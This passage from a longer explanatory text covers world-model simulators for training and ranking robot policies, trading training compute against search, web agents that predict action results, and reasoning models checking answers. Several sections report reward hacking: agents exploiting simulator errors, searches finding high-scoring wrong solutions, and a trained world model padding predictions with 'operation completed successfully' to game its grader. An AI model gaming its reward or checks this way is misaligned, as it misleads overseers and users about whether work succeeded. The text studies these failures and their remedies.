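Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced Genie 3's successor on 27 October in *Genie 4*. The new model can start from a picture as well as from text, and it generates sound. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, it supports only around a minute of continuous interaction, less than Genie 3, and objects can still change over time. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects examples of this that viewers spotted in the company's own videos, including a castle tower that changes from square to round in about 11 seconds.

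Such changes could teach an agent bad habits. Suppose an agent gets a reward for finding a red door. If doors sometimes change colour while out of view, the agent could learn to turn away and back until a red one appears, which would never work in a real building.

Google DeepMind is also trying out Genie 4 for robotics. In one demonstration, the model Gemini 4 Argon writes a step-by-step plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. Genie 3, by contrast, receives an agent's actions but not its goal. Captions are a problem when the aim is to test the robot, because with a caption such as "the robot picks up a cup", Genie 4 may show the robot succeeding even if its movements would have knocked the cup over. For much the same reason, Dreamer 4's world model does not receive the task.

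Popular AI points out that the launch examples did not include a benchmark comparing Genie 4's physics with real measurements, so they give little idea of how well a robot trained in Genie 4 would work outside it.

A language model can also simulate the environment for agents that use websites or software tools. It takes a description of a web page and the agent's click, and describes the page that should come next. An agent can then practise online shopping without placing real orders. The simulation may be wrong, however. If it accepts discount codes that a real shop would refuse, the agent could learn to make up codes.

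### Ranking robots in generated video

Developers can also use a simulator to compare policies they have already trained. This is less demanding than training, because the simulator only has to show which policy is better. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, using Google's video model Veo 2, which they trained further on recordings of robots.

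The simulator starts from the views of four cameras around a two-armed robot. The policy chooses its next movements based on these images, Veo predicts what the cameras would then see, and the policy responds to the predicted images. Each rollout lasts eight seconds, and people judge from the video whether the robot succeeded. The researchers compared eight versions of a policy in the simulator on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran the same comparisons on real robots. Including later experiments, they ran more than 1,600 real trials.

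The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. To measure this, the researchers used the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

Here n is the number of policies. V(i, j) is the difference between the real success rates of policies i and j if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 if it puts them in the right order. A perfect ranking scores 0.

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 30% of the time in reality, and the simulator predicts 50%, 55% and 10%. The simulator ranks the first two in the wrong order. Their real rates differ by 0.2, so the MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.13. Pearson's correlation, which is also reported, is 1 when the predicted rates rise in a straight line with the real ones. Here it is 0.87, even though every prediction is too low.

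Veo's predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones, so they could show which policy was better but not whether that policy was good enough to use. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that predicted success rates do not always match real ones but are still useful for ranking policies.

Choromanski and colleagues also changed the scenes with an image editor, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects to check the predictions. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would harm performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The correlation across these changes was 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06. The videos also showed why the policy failed. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana.

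This lets researchers look for dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In one generated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand on the way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was still on it. The robot behaved the same way when the researchers recreated the scenes with real props. These examples show that the simulator can reveal real dangers, but not how many it misses. It still simulates contact with small objects poorly, and in one video a new object appeared spontaneously.

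A later system, *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026), reports an even closer match, with a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real results and 0.970 when only the rankings are compared. It uses a model instead of human judges to score the robot's progress. Jeon and Ye also trained the simulator partly on its own predictions, because it has to continue from imperfect images during a long rollout. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) shows how other simulators can go wrong over long rollouts, for example by letting the robot drift out of position. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) stresses that the video has to follow the robot's actions faithfully as well as look realistic.

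A high correlation applies only to the kinds of policy the researchers tested. The policies in the Veo study had learned from recordings of people controlling real robots, so they had no chance to learn the simulator's flaws. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator may misjudge a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error. In Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment, the controllers had trained in the dream, and the one with the highest score there played worst in the actual game. A simulator that ranks existing policies almost perfectly could therefore still be a bad place to train new ones.

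### Remedies and what they cost

Randomising the simulation, as Ha and Schmidhuber did, makes cheats less reliable and so less rewarding, but it also makes the simulation less realistic. At a temperature of 1.3, their agent learned a steadier and less risky way of playing but survived for only 753 steps on average, about 30% fewer than at 1.15.

Short rollouts like Dreamer's also leave the agent less time to reach places where the model is wrong. But the agent then needs another way to judge what happens later, such as Dreamer's critic, which can also be wrong. When developers test a finished policy, a short rollout misses whatever happens after it ends, so an eight-second video cannot show whether a robot will later leave the stove on.

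Another approach is to train several models and penalize plans for which their predictions differ. Suppose five models predict that a familiar route will earn 6, 6, 7, 6 and 5, and that an unfamiliar jump will earn 10, 11, 1, 12 and 1. The jump has the higher average, 7 against 6. If the agent subtracts the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the predictions are, from each average, the route scores about 5.4 and the jump about 2.1, so it takes the route.

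An ensemble like this takes about five times as much compute to train and run as a single model. It may also discourage the agent from taking a good action just because the action is unfamiliar. If all five models learned from the same recordings, they may agree on the same wrong prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly thought that earlier methods for estimating a model's uncertainty helped with exploitation but didn't fully solve it.

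Continuing to collect real data, as every Dreamer before Dreamer 4 did, addresses the cause more directly. An agent that has learned to cheat is especially useful for this because it seeks out the situations that the model gets wrong. If the *Doom* agent tried to make a fireball vanish in the real game, it would get hit, and the recording would give the model an example of what should have happened.

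Ha and Schmidhuber needed only one round of data collection for their simple games but expected harder tasks to need many. They also suggested rewarding the agent for finding situations that its model predicts badly. This only takes time in a video game, but a robot that seeks out such situations could damage itself or hurt someone. Real trials are also slow and expensive, which is why developers wanted a simulator.

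Choromanski and colleagues recommend combining large-scale simulation with careful, small-scale tests on real robots. If the policies were trained in the simulator, those tests should include the policies with the highest simulated scores, since a policy that exploits flaws in the simulator is likely to be among them.

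## Trading training compute for search compute

A developer who wants a stronger chess program can train it for longer or let it search for longer before each move. Training uses compute (computation) once, before any game, while search uses it at every move. Test-time compute is the compute an agent uses on a single decision or problem after training. Within limits, one kind of compute can replace the other, so a weaker policy that searches more can match a stronger one that searches less.

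### An exchange rate for Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this exchange in Hex, where two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size, and Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved copies of them during training. The copies played about 700 million games against each other, and Jones calculated their Elo ratings from the results. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

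During training, every agent searched 64 positions per move. For the final comparison on the 9×9 board, Jones varied the number from 1 (the network alone) to 512. For a given standard of play, ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much search.

Suppose an agent has to search 225 positions per move to play at a certain level. With ten times the training, it would need to search only 225/15 = 15 positions, and with 100 times the training, only one. More training could still improve its play after that, but it couldn't reduce the search any further. At the same rate, k times as much training cuts the search by a factor of about k^1.18, so doubling the training cuts it by a factor of about 2.3.

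Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement, and was surprised that one could so easily be traded for the other. Jones suggests that the explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the agent's moves in every position it might face.

Whether more training or more search uses less total compute depends on how often people will use the agent. Suppose training uses 1 million units of compute and a game with a large search uses 15. Ten times as much training would use another 9 million units and save 14 units per game, so it would reduce total compute only after about 640,000 games.

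### Other kinds of task

Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) extended the Hex study, compared Hex with other tasks, and found that the rate changes as agents improve. The code results in the table come from AlphaCode, a DeepMind program that writes many candidate solutions to a programming problem.

| Task | Extra compute per problem | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
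| Hex, weak play | 40 times | 10 times |
| Hex, strong play | 13 times | 40 times |
| Code, if the program can submit only ten solutions | 28 times | 10 times |
| Code, if it can test every solution | up to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

In Hex, the tradeoff between training compute and search compute disappears at perfect play. The last row stands out because testing a program takes little compute, so AlphaCode can keep trying programs until one works. Epoch AI has low confidence in this row because it extrapolated the curve over twice the range of the data.

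A company can also use more training compute to reduce the compute needed for each use of a language model. Training a smaller model on more data can cut the compute per use to about a fifth, but it takes about 16 times as much training compute. This can be worthwhile for a model with millions of users.

For language models, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a rule of thumb that ten times the test-time compute often helps as much as three to ten times the initial training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It measures test-time compute in tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. To score 70%, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many, which is close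 to Jones's rate for Hex.

### Turning search into reflex

Training can replace search partly because a network can learn what earlier searches found. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes Expert Iteration, which pairs a slow tree search (the expert) with a fast network (the apprentice), and tests it on Hex. The search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, the network trains to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that AlphaZero also works this way.

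Training MuZero distils its search into the network. In the earlier example, move B had a prior of 0.2 but received 35 of the 50 visits, so training moves its prior towards 0.7. A network that learned this target exactly would rank B first without searching. Its next search would start with B and could spend more of its simulations on the opponent's replies.

The network may apply what it has learned to similar positions that no search has examined. It can also learn the search's mistakes. If the search missed a strong reply to B, the network would learn to play B anyway.

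*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of MuZero's performance comes from search during training and how much from search afterwards. The eight tasks included Atari games, simulated control tasks, the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban* and Go on a 9×9 board. The table gives the median score on a scale where an untrained agent scores 0% and the full version of MuZero scores 100%.

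| What the agent uses tree search for | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looks one step ahead to compute its training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets for the policy | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit came during training, when search gave the policy better moves to imitate and led the agent into more useful situations. Search during the final test made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task where the agent swings a two-jointed pendulum upright. Looking only two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable results, even in *Sokoban* and Go.

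More search in the final test could lower scores. With 625 simulations per action, far more than in training, the agents' median score was 4.7 percentage points below its usual level. Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator typically added only about two points, so errors in the model were not the only problem. The search also relies on the network's value estimates, which seem less accurate for actions the agent rarely takes.

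Hamrick and colleagues also tested agents on unfamiliar mazes in a small version of *Pac-Man*, since an agent may have little need to plan in an environment it has practised in for a long time. Searching with the learned model helped only slightly. Searching with the exact simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than they would have after training on the new mazes. One possible reason is that MuZero's rollouts usually end with a learned value estimate, which may be wrong in a new maze.

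### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) distilled the search of Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days to produce. They then trained the transformer to predict these estimates. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

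The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. It could not have memorised most of the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

The researchers also held a tournament between programs. The table lists the better of two versions without tree search for each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source program.

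| Program | Rating without tree search | Rating with tree search |
|---|---|---|
| The 270-million-parameter network | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | 2711 |

Without search, the new network beat AlphaZero's networks but not the program used to train it. Search still raised the ratings of both AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero by over 400 points. A player with that rating advantage can expect to score over 90% of the available points in a match.

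The network's input did not include earlier positions, so it could not detect when it was about to draw by repetition. In overwhelmingly winning positions, many moves had almost the same score, and the network sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. To address this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so those parts of the network's games did involve search.

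In other positions, the network resembles the model-free agent with cached values. It scores each move but is not designed to predict the positions that follow. Stockfish had tested the moves beforehand, and the network learned to reproduce the results. A learned reflex can therefore be the stored result of billions of trials, possibly run by another program. Strong play alone is not evidence of search, but it does not rule search out either, since a network could learn to look ahead within its own layers.

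### How language models use test-time compute

A language model can use extra compute to write several answers and choose one, reason longer before answering, or search over the steps of a solution.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) studied repeated sampling on a set of real software problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt passed the project's automatic tests, which are an external check. Five attempts per problem by this model solved more than one attempt by the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6% against 26.7%) and cost $10.80 in total instead of $51.

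*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of using test-time compute on competition maths problems, with a version of Google's PaLM 2. One was a search over solution steps, for which the researchers trained a second model to estimate, after each step, how likely the solution was to end correctly. This estimate is a value, like the one MuZero uses. The language model might write 16 possible first steps. The search would then keep the four with the highest values, have the model write four continuations of each, and repeat this until the solutions were complete.

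This search did better than independent attempts on fairly hard problems. On easy ones, searching more made the results worse, because the search found solutions that scored well without being right. Some of these solutions repeated empty steps, and others stopped after one or two steps. This is much like model exploitation, except that the errors are in the value model rather than a world model. By choosing a method according to each problem's difficulty, the researchers could use about a quarter of the compute and still match the usual approach of picking the best of many independent answers.

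They also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger. To make the comparison fair, they gave both the same total compute for training and use. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can spend

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its normal compute on each question. R is the number of tokens the model will write in its lifetime divided by the number it trained on, and the 3 is there because training on a token costs about three times as much as writing one. With M at 14 and R at 0.16, the small model gets about 258 times its normal compute per question. If R is 22, it gets only about 16 times. The small model generally won on easy and medium questions when R was low. The large model tended to win on hard questions or when R was high.

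### Recent score curves

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how newer models' scores rise with the number of tokens they can use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven sets of tasks. The token limit per attempt ranged from 5 million to 100 million, up to 1,000 times the usual limit on some tests. The models could submit answers repeatedly.

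AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose by about 22% with up to 5 million tokens. But on the medical test HealthBench, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. The models gained most where they could check their work, for example by running code.

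In AISI's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. If a doubling adds 5 percentage points, raising the budget from 1 million to 8 million tokens adds 15 points, but gaining another 15 requires raising it to 64 million. The testing software notified the models when they had succeeded, so they might do less well on tasks without that feedback.

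Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed equally often on tasks that take about 14 hours. A safety test with a low token limit can therefore make a model look much less capable than it would be for someone willing to pay for more tokens.

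How much extra tokens help also depends on the task. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information. On one kind of task, GPT-6.1 Sol used about five times as many tokens as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and scored 3.2 points higher. On another, it used about four times as many and scored 27.1 points higher.

### Why returns flatten

More attempts help only if the agent can pick out a good one. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write up to 10,000 answers to each maths problem in a set. Increasing the number of answers from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when the researchers had to select an answer without knowing which was correct, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

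Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* that majority voting with more votes settles on the model's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. Ten attempts have a 97% chance of including the right answer. But with enough votes, the most common wrong answer will almost always win, whereas a single attempt would be right 30% of the time.

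Newer models also generate correct answers that selection methods fail to pick. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.4% by majority vote on a set of hard problems, although at least one of its attempts was correct on 63.6% of them. A better checker raised the score to 54.4%. In *InfoOrgBench*, combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra changed its score by at most half a point, while choosing the best run using a reference answer would have added 4.5 points.

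Automatic tests are better at selecting among attempts, but a wrong program can pass them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports earlier findings that these false passes limit how much repeated attempts can help, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

A second reason is that attempts at the same problem tend to fail together. If a model's success rate on a problem is θ, the average chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

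1 − E[(1 − θ)ⁿ]

where E takes the average over all the problems. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time on every problem. With ten attempts each, it will solve about 97% of them. Now suppose it succeeds 60% of the time on half of the problems and never on the other half. Its average is still 30%, but ten attempts will solve only about 50%, and further attempts will add almost nothing.

Longer reasoning can also stop helping. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two fairly small open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each competition mathematics problem. Their accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. The models in AISI's tests kept improving into the millions of tokens on some tasks, so the 12,000-token peak is not a general limit.

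Some problems remain unsolved with any practical amount of search compute. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the older Pythia models solved none of a set of programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found, across 19 open models, that extra compute could not make up for a problem being too difficult for the model. On the hardest questions in Snell and colleagues' study, no way of using test-time compute helped much, and a larger model with more training was a better use of compute.

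## Language-model agents that predict the result of an action first

A language-model agent can also use test-time compute to predict what its actions would do. For example, before it clicks a button on a web page, it can prompt a language model to predict how the page would change, score the prediction, and click or try something else. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that some of these agents compare the predicted results of several actions, while others use a prediction to check an action they have already proposed. An ordinary language model can often serve as the world model, because its training text includes a lot about how shops, computers and kitchens work.

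### Reasoning via Planning

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early agent of this kind, Reasoning via Planning (RAP). RAP uses one prompt to have a language model propose or rate actions, and another to have the same model describe the state that would follow.

RAP's main test was Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order. Suppose red must end up on yellow, and orange on red. If the agent puts orange on red first, it gets stuck, because it can't pick up red with another block on top. RAP can find this out without moving a block. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search like MuZero's, but its states are descriptions in words. At the edge of the tree, RAP lists the possible actions, and the language model predicts the state after each one. MuZero would stop there and use a learned value. RAP instead continues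 from one of the predicted states, taking the action with the best immediate reward at each step, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit. It uses the rewards collected along the way in place of a learned value.

RAP's score for choosing which action to follow leaves out MuZero's prior:

Q + w √(ln N / n)

where Q is the action's value so far, N is the number of visits to the current state, n is the number of visits to the state the action leads to, and w sets how much the search explores. If w is 1, an action with a Q of 0.6 and eight of ten visits scores 1.14. An action with a Q of 0.4 and the other two visits scores 1.47, so the search tries that one next.

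In Blocksworld, the reward combines the probability the language model assigns to the action with the number of goal conditions the predicted state meets. The table shows how often each method solved puzzles of different lengths.

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, writing a plan directly | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of ten direct plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
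| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, writing a plan directly | 50% | 63% | 40% |

The second row shows that RAP's advantage doesn't come only from having more attempts. But RAP also had help the direct planners lacked, since it chose from a list of legal moves and compared each predicted state with the goal.

### Whether to press "Buy Now"

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to web browsing. Its agent, WebDreamer, has GPT-4o suggest several actions and drop the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o then describes how each remaining action would change the page, and rates the result 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong. WebDreamer averages several ratings for each action, takes the action with the highest average, and repeats the process on the real page that results.

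Suppose the task is to buy a blue 1.7-litre kettle for under £40. The page shows a blue kettle for £35, but the size menu is set to 1 litre.

| Action | Predicted result | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press "Buy Now" | Checkout opens with the 1-litre kettle | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Choose 1.7 litres | The page shows the larger kettle and its price | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Search for "blue kettle" | A list of kettles appears | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.33 |

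WebDreamer chooses the larger size. If the real page then shows a price of £38, "Buy Now" will probably get the highest rating in the next round. If the price is £45, the agent should look for another kettle.

WebDreamer meets all four requirements for an internal test. To test whether the predictions matter, Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the actions without first predicting their results. This version did only slightly better than acting directly, and much worse than the full WebDreamer.

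The table compares success rates on three sets of tasks. VisualWebArena uses copies of websites that the researchers host themselves, and the other two use real websites.

| Method | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting directly | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Tree search on the site itself | 26.2% | – | – |

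The gain on Mind2Web-Live is only five tasks. The success rates are also low by today's standards, so the comparison between methods matters more than the absolute numbers.

### Why searching on a live site is unsafe

A tree search on the website itself clicks through some options, then goes back to try others. In VisualWebArena, the search could go back by resetting the website and repeating the clicks that led to the earlier page. An agent can't reset a real shop this way. If the search presses "Buy Now" to see what happens, it may place an order that the browser's back button won't cancel, even if it later chooses a harmless route. Creating an account or changing privacy settings causes similar problems.

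Tree search is also slow, averaging 786 seconds on shopping tasks, compared with 179 for WebDreamer and 88 for the agent that acted directly. But where resets were possible, tree search solved about six more tasks than WebDreamer, probably because it used real pages instead of predicted ones.

An agent can also make predictions only before the one step it can't undo. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in WebShop, a simulated shop where checking out ends the task. Before checking out, the agent used a world model to predict whether the purchase would succeed. If the model predicted failure, the agent kept shopping.

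With up to four checks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 51.0% to 53.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%. With up to 50 checks, the rates were only 51.5% and 62%. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks fill the agent's context with unfamiliar material and change how it behaves. The success rates don't show how many wrong purchases the checks prevented. A check also won't prevent a bad purchase if the world model wrongly predicts success.

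### Training language models to predict consequences

Gu and colleagues also trained a small world model, Dreamer-7B, which is unrelated to Hafner's Dreamer. A program took random actions on websites and saved screenshots from before and after each one. A larger model then described what had changed. This process produced over 3.1 million training examples. With Dreamer-7B as its world model, WebDreamer succeeded on 35% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, close to the 37% it reached with GPT-4o.

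Computer programs suit this kind of training because running them gives the correct answer. *CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, introduced Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that can simulate Python code step by step. If a program sets x to 3 and then doubles it, the model should predict that x is 3 after the first line and 6 after the second. A coding agent could use such predictions to find a mistake before running the program. With extra test-time compute, the model solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. But Meta's team describes the model's coding performance as strong independently of its world modelling, so this score doesn't measure how much the simulation helps.

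In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), the policy itself learns to make predictions. According to *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), which reproduced the method, the agent learns to predict the next observation from the interaction so far and a possible action. This saves time because the agent does not need to run a separate simulator when it acts. Its choices may therefore be reflexes shaped by practice at prediction. Li and colleagues found that similar training before reinforcement learning led to higher final success rates in simulated household tasks and science experiments.

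*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, trained two world models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, search engines, phones and other environments. On a benchmark that compares predictions with what happened, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It scored only 37.8 on predicting search results, but that was the best of any model tested.

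In a separate experiment, the team gave an agent model extra training in predicting what an environment would do next, without letting it use tools. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. The explicit predictions in its reasoning were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

One task was to set up a mailing list on a server that kept rejecting the list's address. Before the extra training, the model predicted that changing the mail's route would be enough, and it ran out of time trying variations of that change. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the route. It added the address to the server's list of known recipients, which solved the problem.

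This looks like an internal test, because the model dropped a plan after predicting that it would fail. The overall gains are weaker evidence. The only comparison was with an earlier version of the model, so some of the improvement may come from extra practice at reasoning in general.

Training a predictor can also create a safety risk. The team scored predictions partly with another language model, and the world model learned to raise its scores by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions. An agent that relied on this model might take an action that would really fail. The team reduced the problem by adding automatic checks and requiring exact matches where only one output could be right.

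### How far ahead the predictions hold

Each predicted state becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so errors can build up. If a model predicts each step correctly 79% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 49% chance of getting three steps in a row right and about a 10% chance of getting ten.

Li and colleagues' world model is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. They measured its accuracy one step ahead and over whole tasks, but not at each step in between. For whole tasks, they let agents work inside the world model and then repeated the same actions in the real environment. The last column gives the success rate of these repeated actions divided by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start.

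| Environment | Next state exactly right | Success kept over a whole task |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 67% |

A plan can still work even if the model makes many small prediction errors. In TextWorld, a prediction counted as wrong if it described the right state in different words, and in a shop it may not matter if the model gets the price of an unwanted product wrong. WebShop is harder mainly because the model has to guess what a search will find. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, a GPT-4o agent kept nearly 100% of its success, up from 56%.

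Longer plans also fail more often in Blocksworld. With Llama-2 70B and examples of mixed lengths, RAP solved 74% of six-step puzzles, 48% of eight-step, 17% of ten-step and 9% of twelve-step puzzles. These figures reflect both prediction errors and the difficulty of searching for a longer plan.

WebDreamer did best when it looked one step ahead. With two or three steps, it still beat the agent that acted directly, but by a smaller margin. GPT-4o tended to imagine convenient next actions that the predicted page didn't offer, so every option seemed to lead towards success.

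*InJePA* (2026) measured the error in predicted states at different depths, but in a visual navigation system rather than a language model. The error rose by 19% between the fourth and eighth steps. The system reached its destination 64% of the time when it planned four steps ahead and 58% when it planned eight.

Even a single step can be hard to predict. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic environment may not fit into one prompt, which may therefore leave out the detail that determines the result.

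### When to stop simulating and look

An agent may trust its predictions even when it could easily check them. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied around 4,000 attempts at software problems by models from the time of OpenAI's o1. Some agents kept planning without acting. Others issued a series of dependent commands, assuming each would work, or gave up because they predicted failure. A language model scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for how much the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback. Models with higher scores solved fewer problems.

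This correlation doesn't prove that ignoring feedback caused the failures, because an agent that is already stuck may plan more and act less. It also doesn't mean that agents should think less, since o1 solved more problems with high reasoning effort than with low effort (29.1% against 21.0%) and had a slightly lower score (2.4 against 2.8).

Better predictions alone may not help either. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of the environment, so the predictions were always right. Six of the nine did worse on average than without the copy. Llama-4-Maverick, which used the copy in almost every task, fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% in one game but gained only one point overall. Requiring the models to simulate before acting lowered average performance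 on every task.

Some models repeatedly made new plans after each simulation without making progress. Each simulation also counted towards the limit on steps, which may explain part of the loss. Models also tended to use simulation to confirm a single guess. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them, which WebDreamer's program does automatically.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) argues that longer reasoning before an action can't give an agent new information about its environment. It proposes training web agents to take more steps instead, so that they can explore, go back and change their plans. The agent could use thousands of tokens to predict the kettle's price, for example, but choosing the larger size shows the price immediately and is easy to undo.

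Observing the result after acting also has limits. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that deleting a file may produce no informative output, so an agent may have to check the folder to see what changed. By then the file may be permanently lost. It therefore makes sense for an agent to act and observe when a step takes little effort and can be undone, and to simulate the step first otherwise. But the agent also has to predict which steps can be undone, and it can get this wrong, for example if it doesn't expect a button labelled "Continue" to place an order.

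## How reasoning models draft, check and correct answers

A language model can test an answer internally in much the same way as it tests an action. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They often draft an answer, check it and start again if it fails the check.

Suppose a shirt costs £40 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. A reasoning model might go through these steps:

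1. Draft: add 20% to £40, which gives £48.
2. Check: a 20% discount on £48 would take off £9.60 and leave £38.40. The shirt costs £40, so £48 is wrong.
3. Restart: £40 is 80% of the original price, so the original price is 40/0.8 = £50.
4. Check again: a 20% discount on £50 takes off £10 and leaves £40.

If the written reasoning determines the answer, this meets all four requirements for an internal test. The model forms a candidate (£48), predicts the sale price it would lead to, drops it because the prediction is wrong, and gives a different answer as a result. The check works because it runs the calculation in the opposite direction. If the model had repeated the first step, it would have got £48 again and missed the error.

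### How rewarding right answers produces checks

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in *Nature*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek produced this behaviour with reinforcement learning. The researchers started from a language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and told it to write its reasoning before its answer. They gave it no examples of good reasoning.

For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and a program rewarded the ones with the right answer. For maths questions, the program compared the final answer with the correct one. For programming questions, it ran the code on test cases. The model also got a reward for using the required layout.

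The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the others to the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

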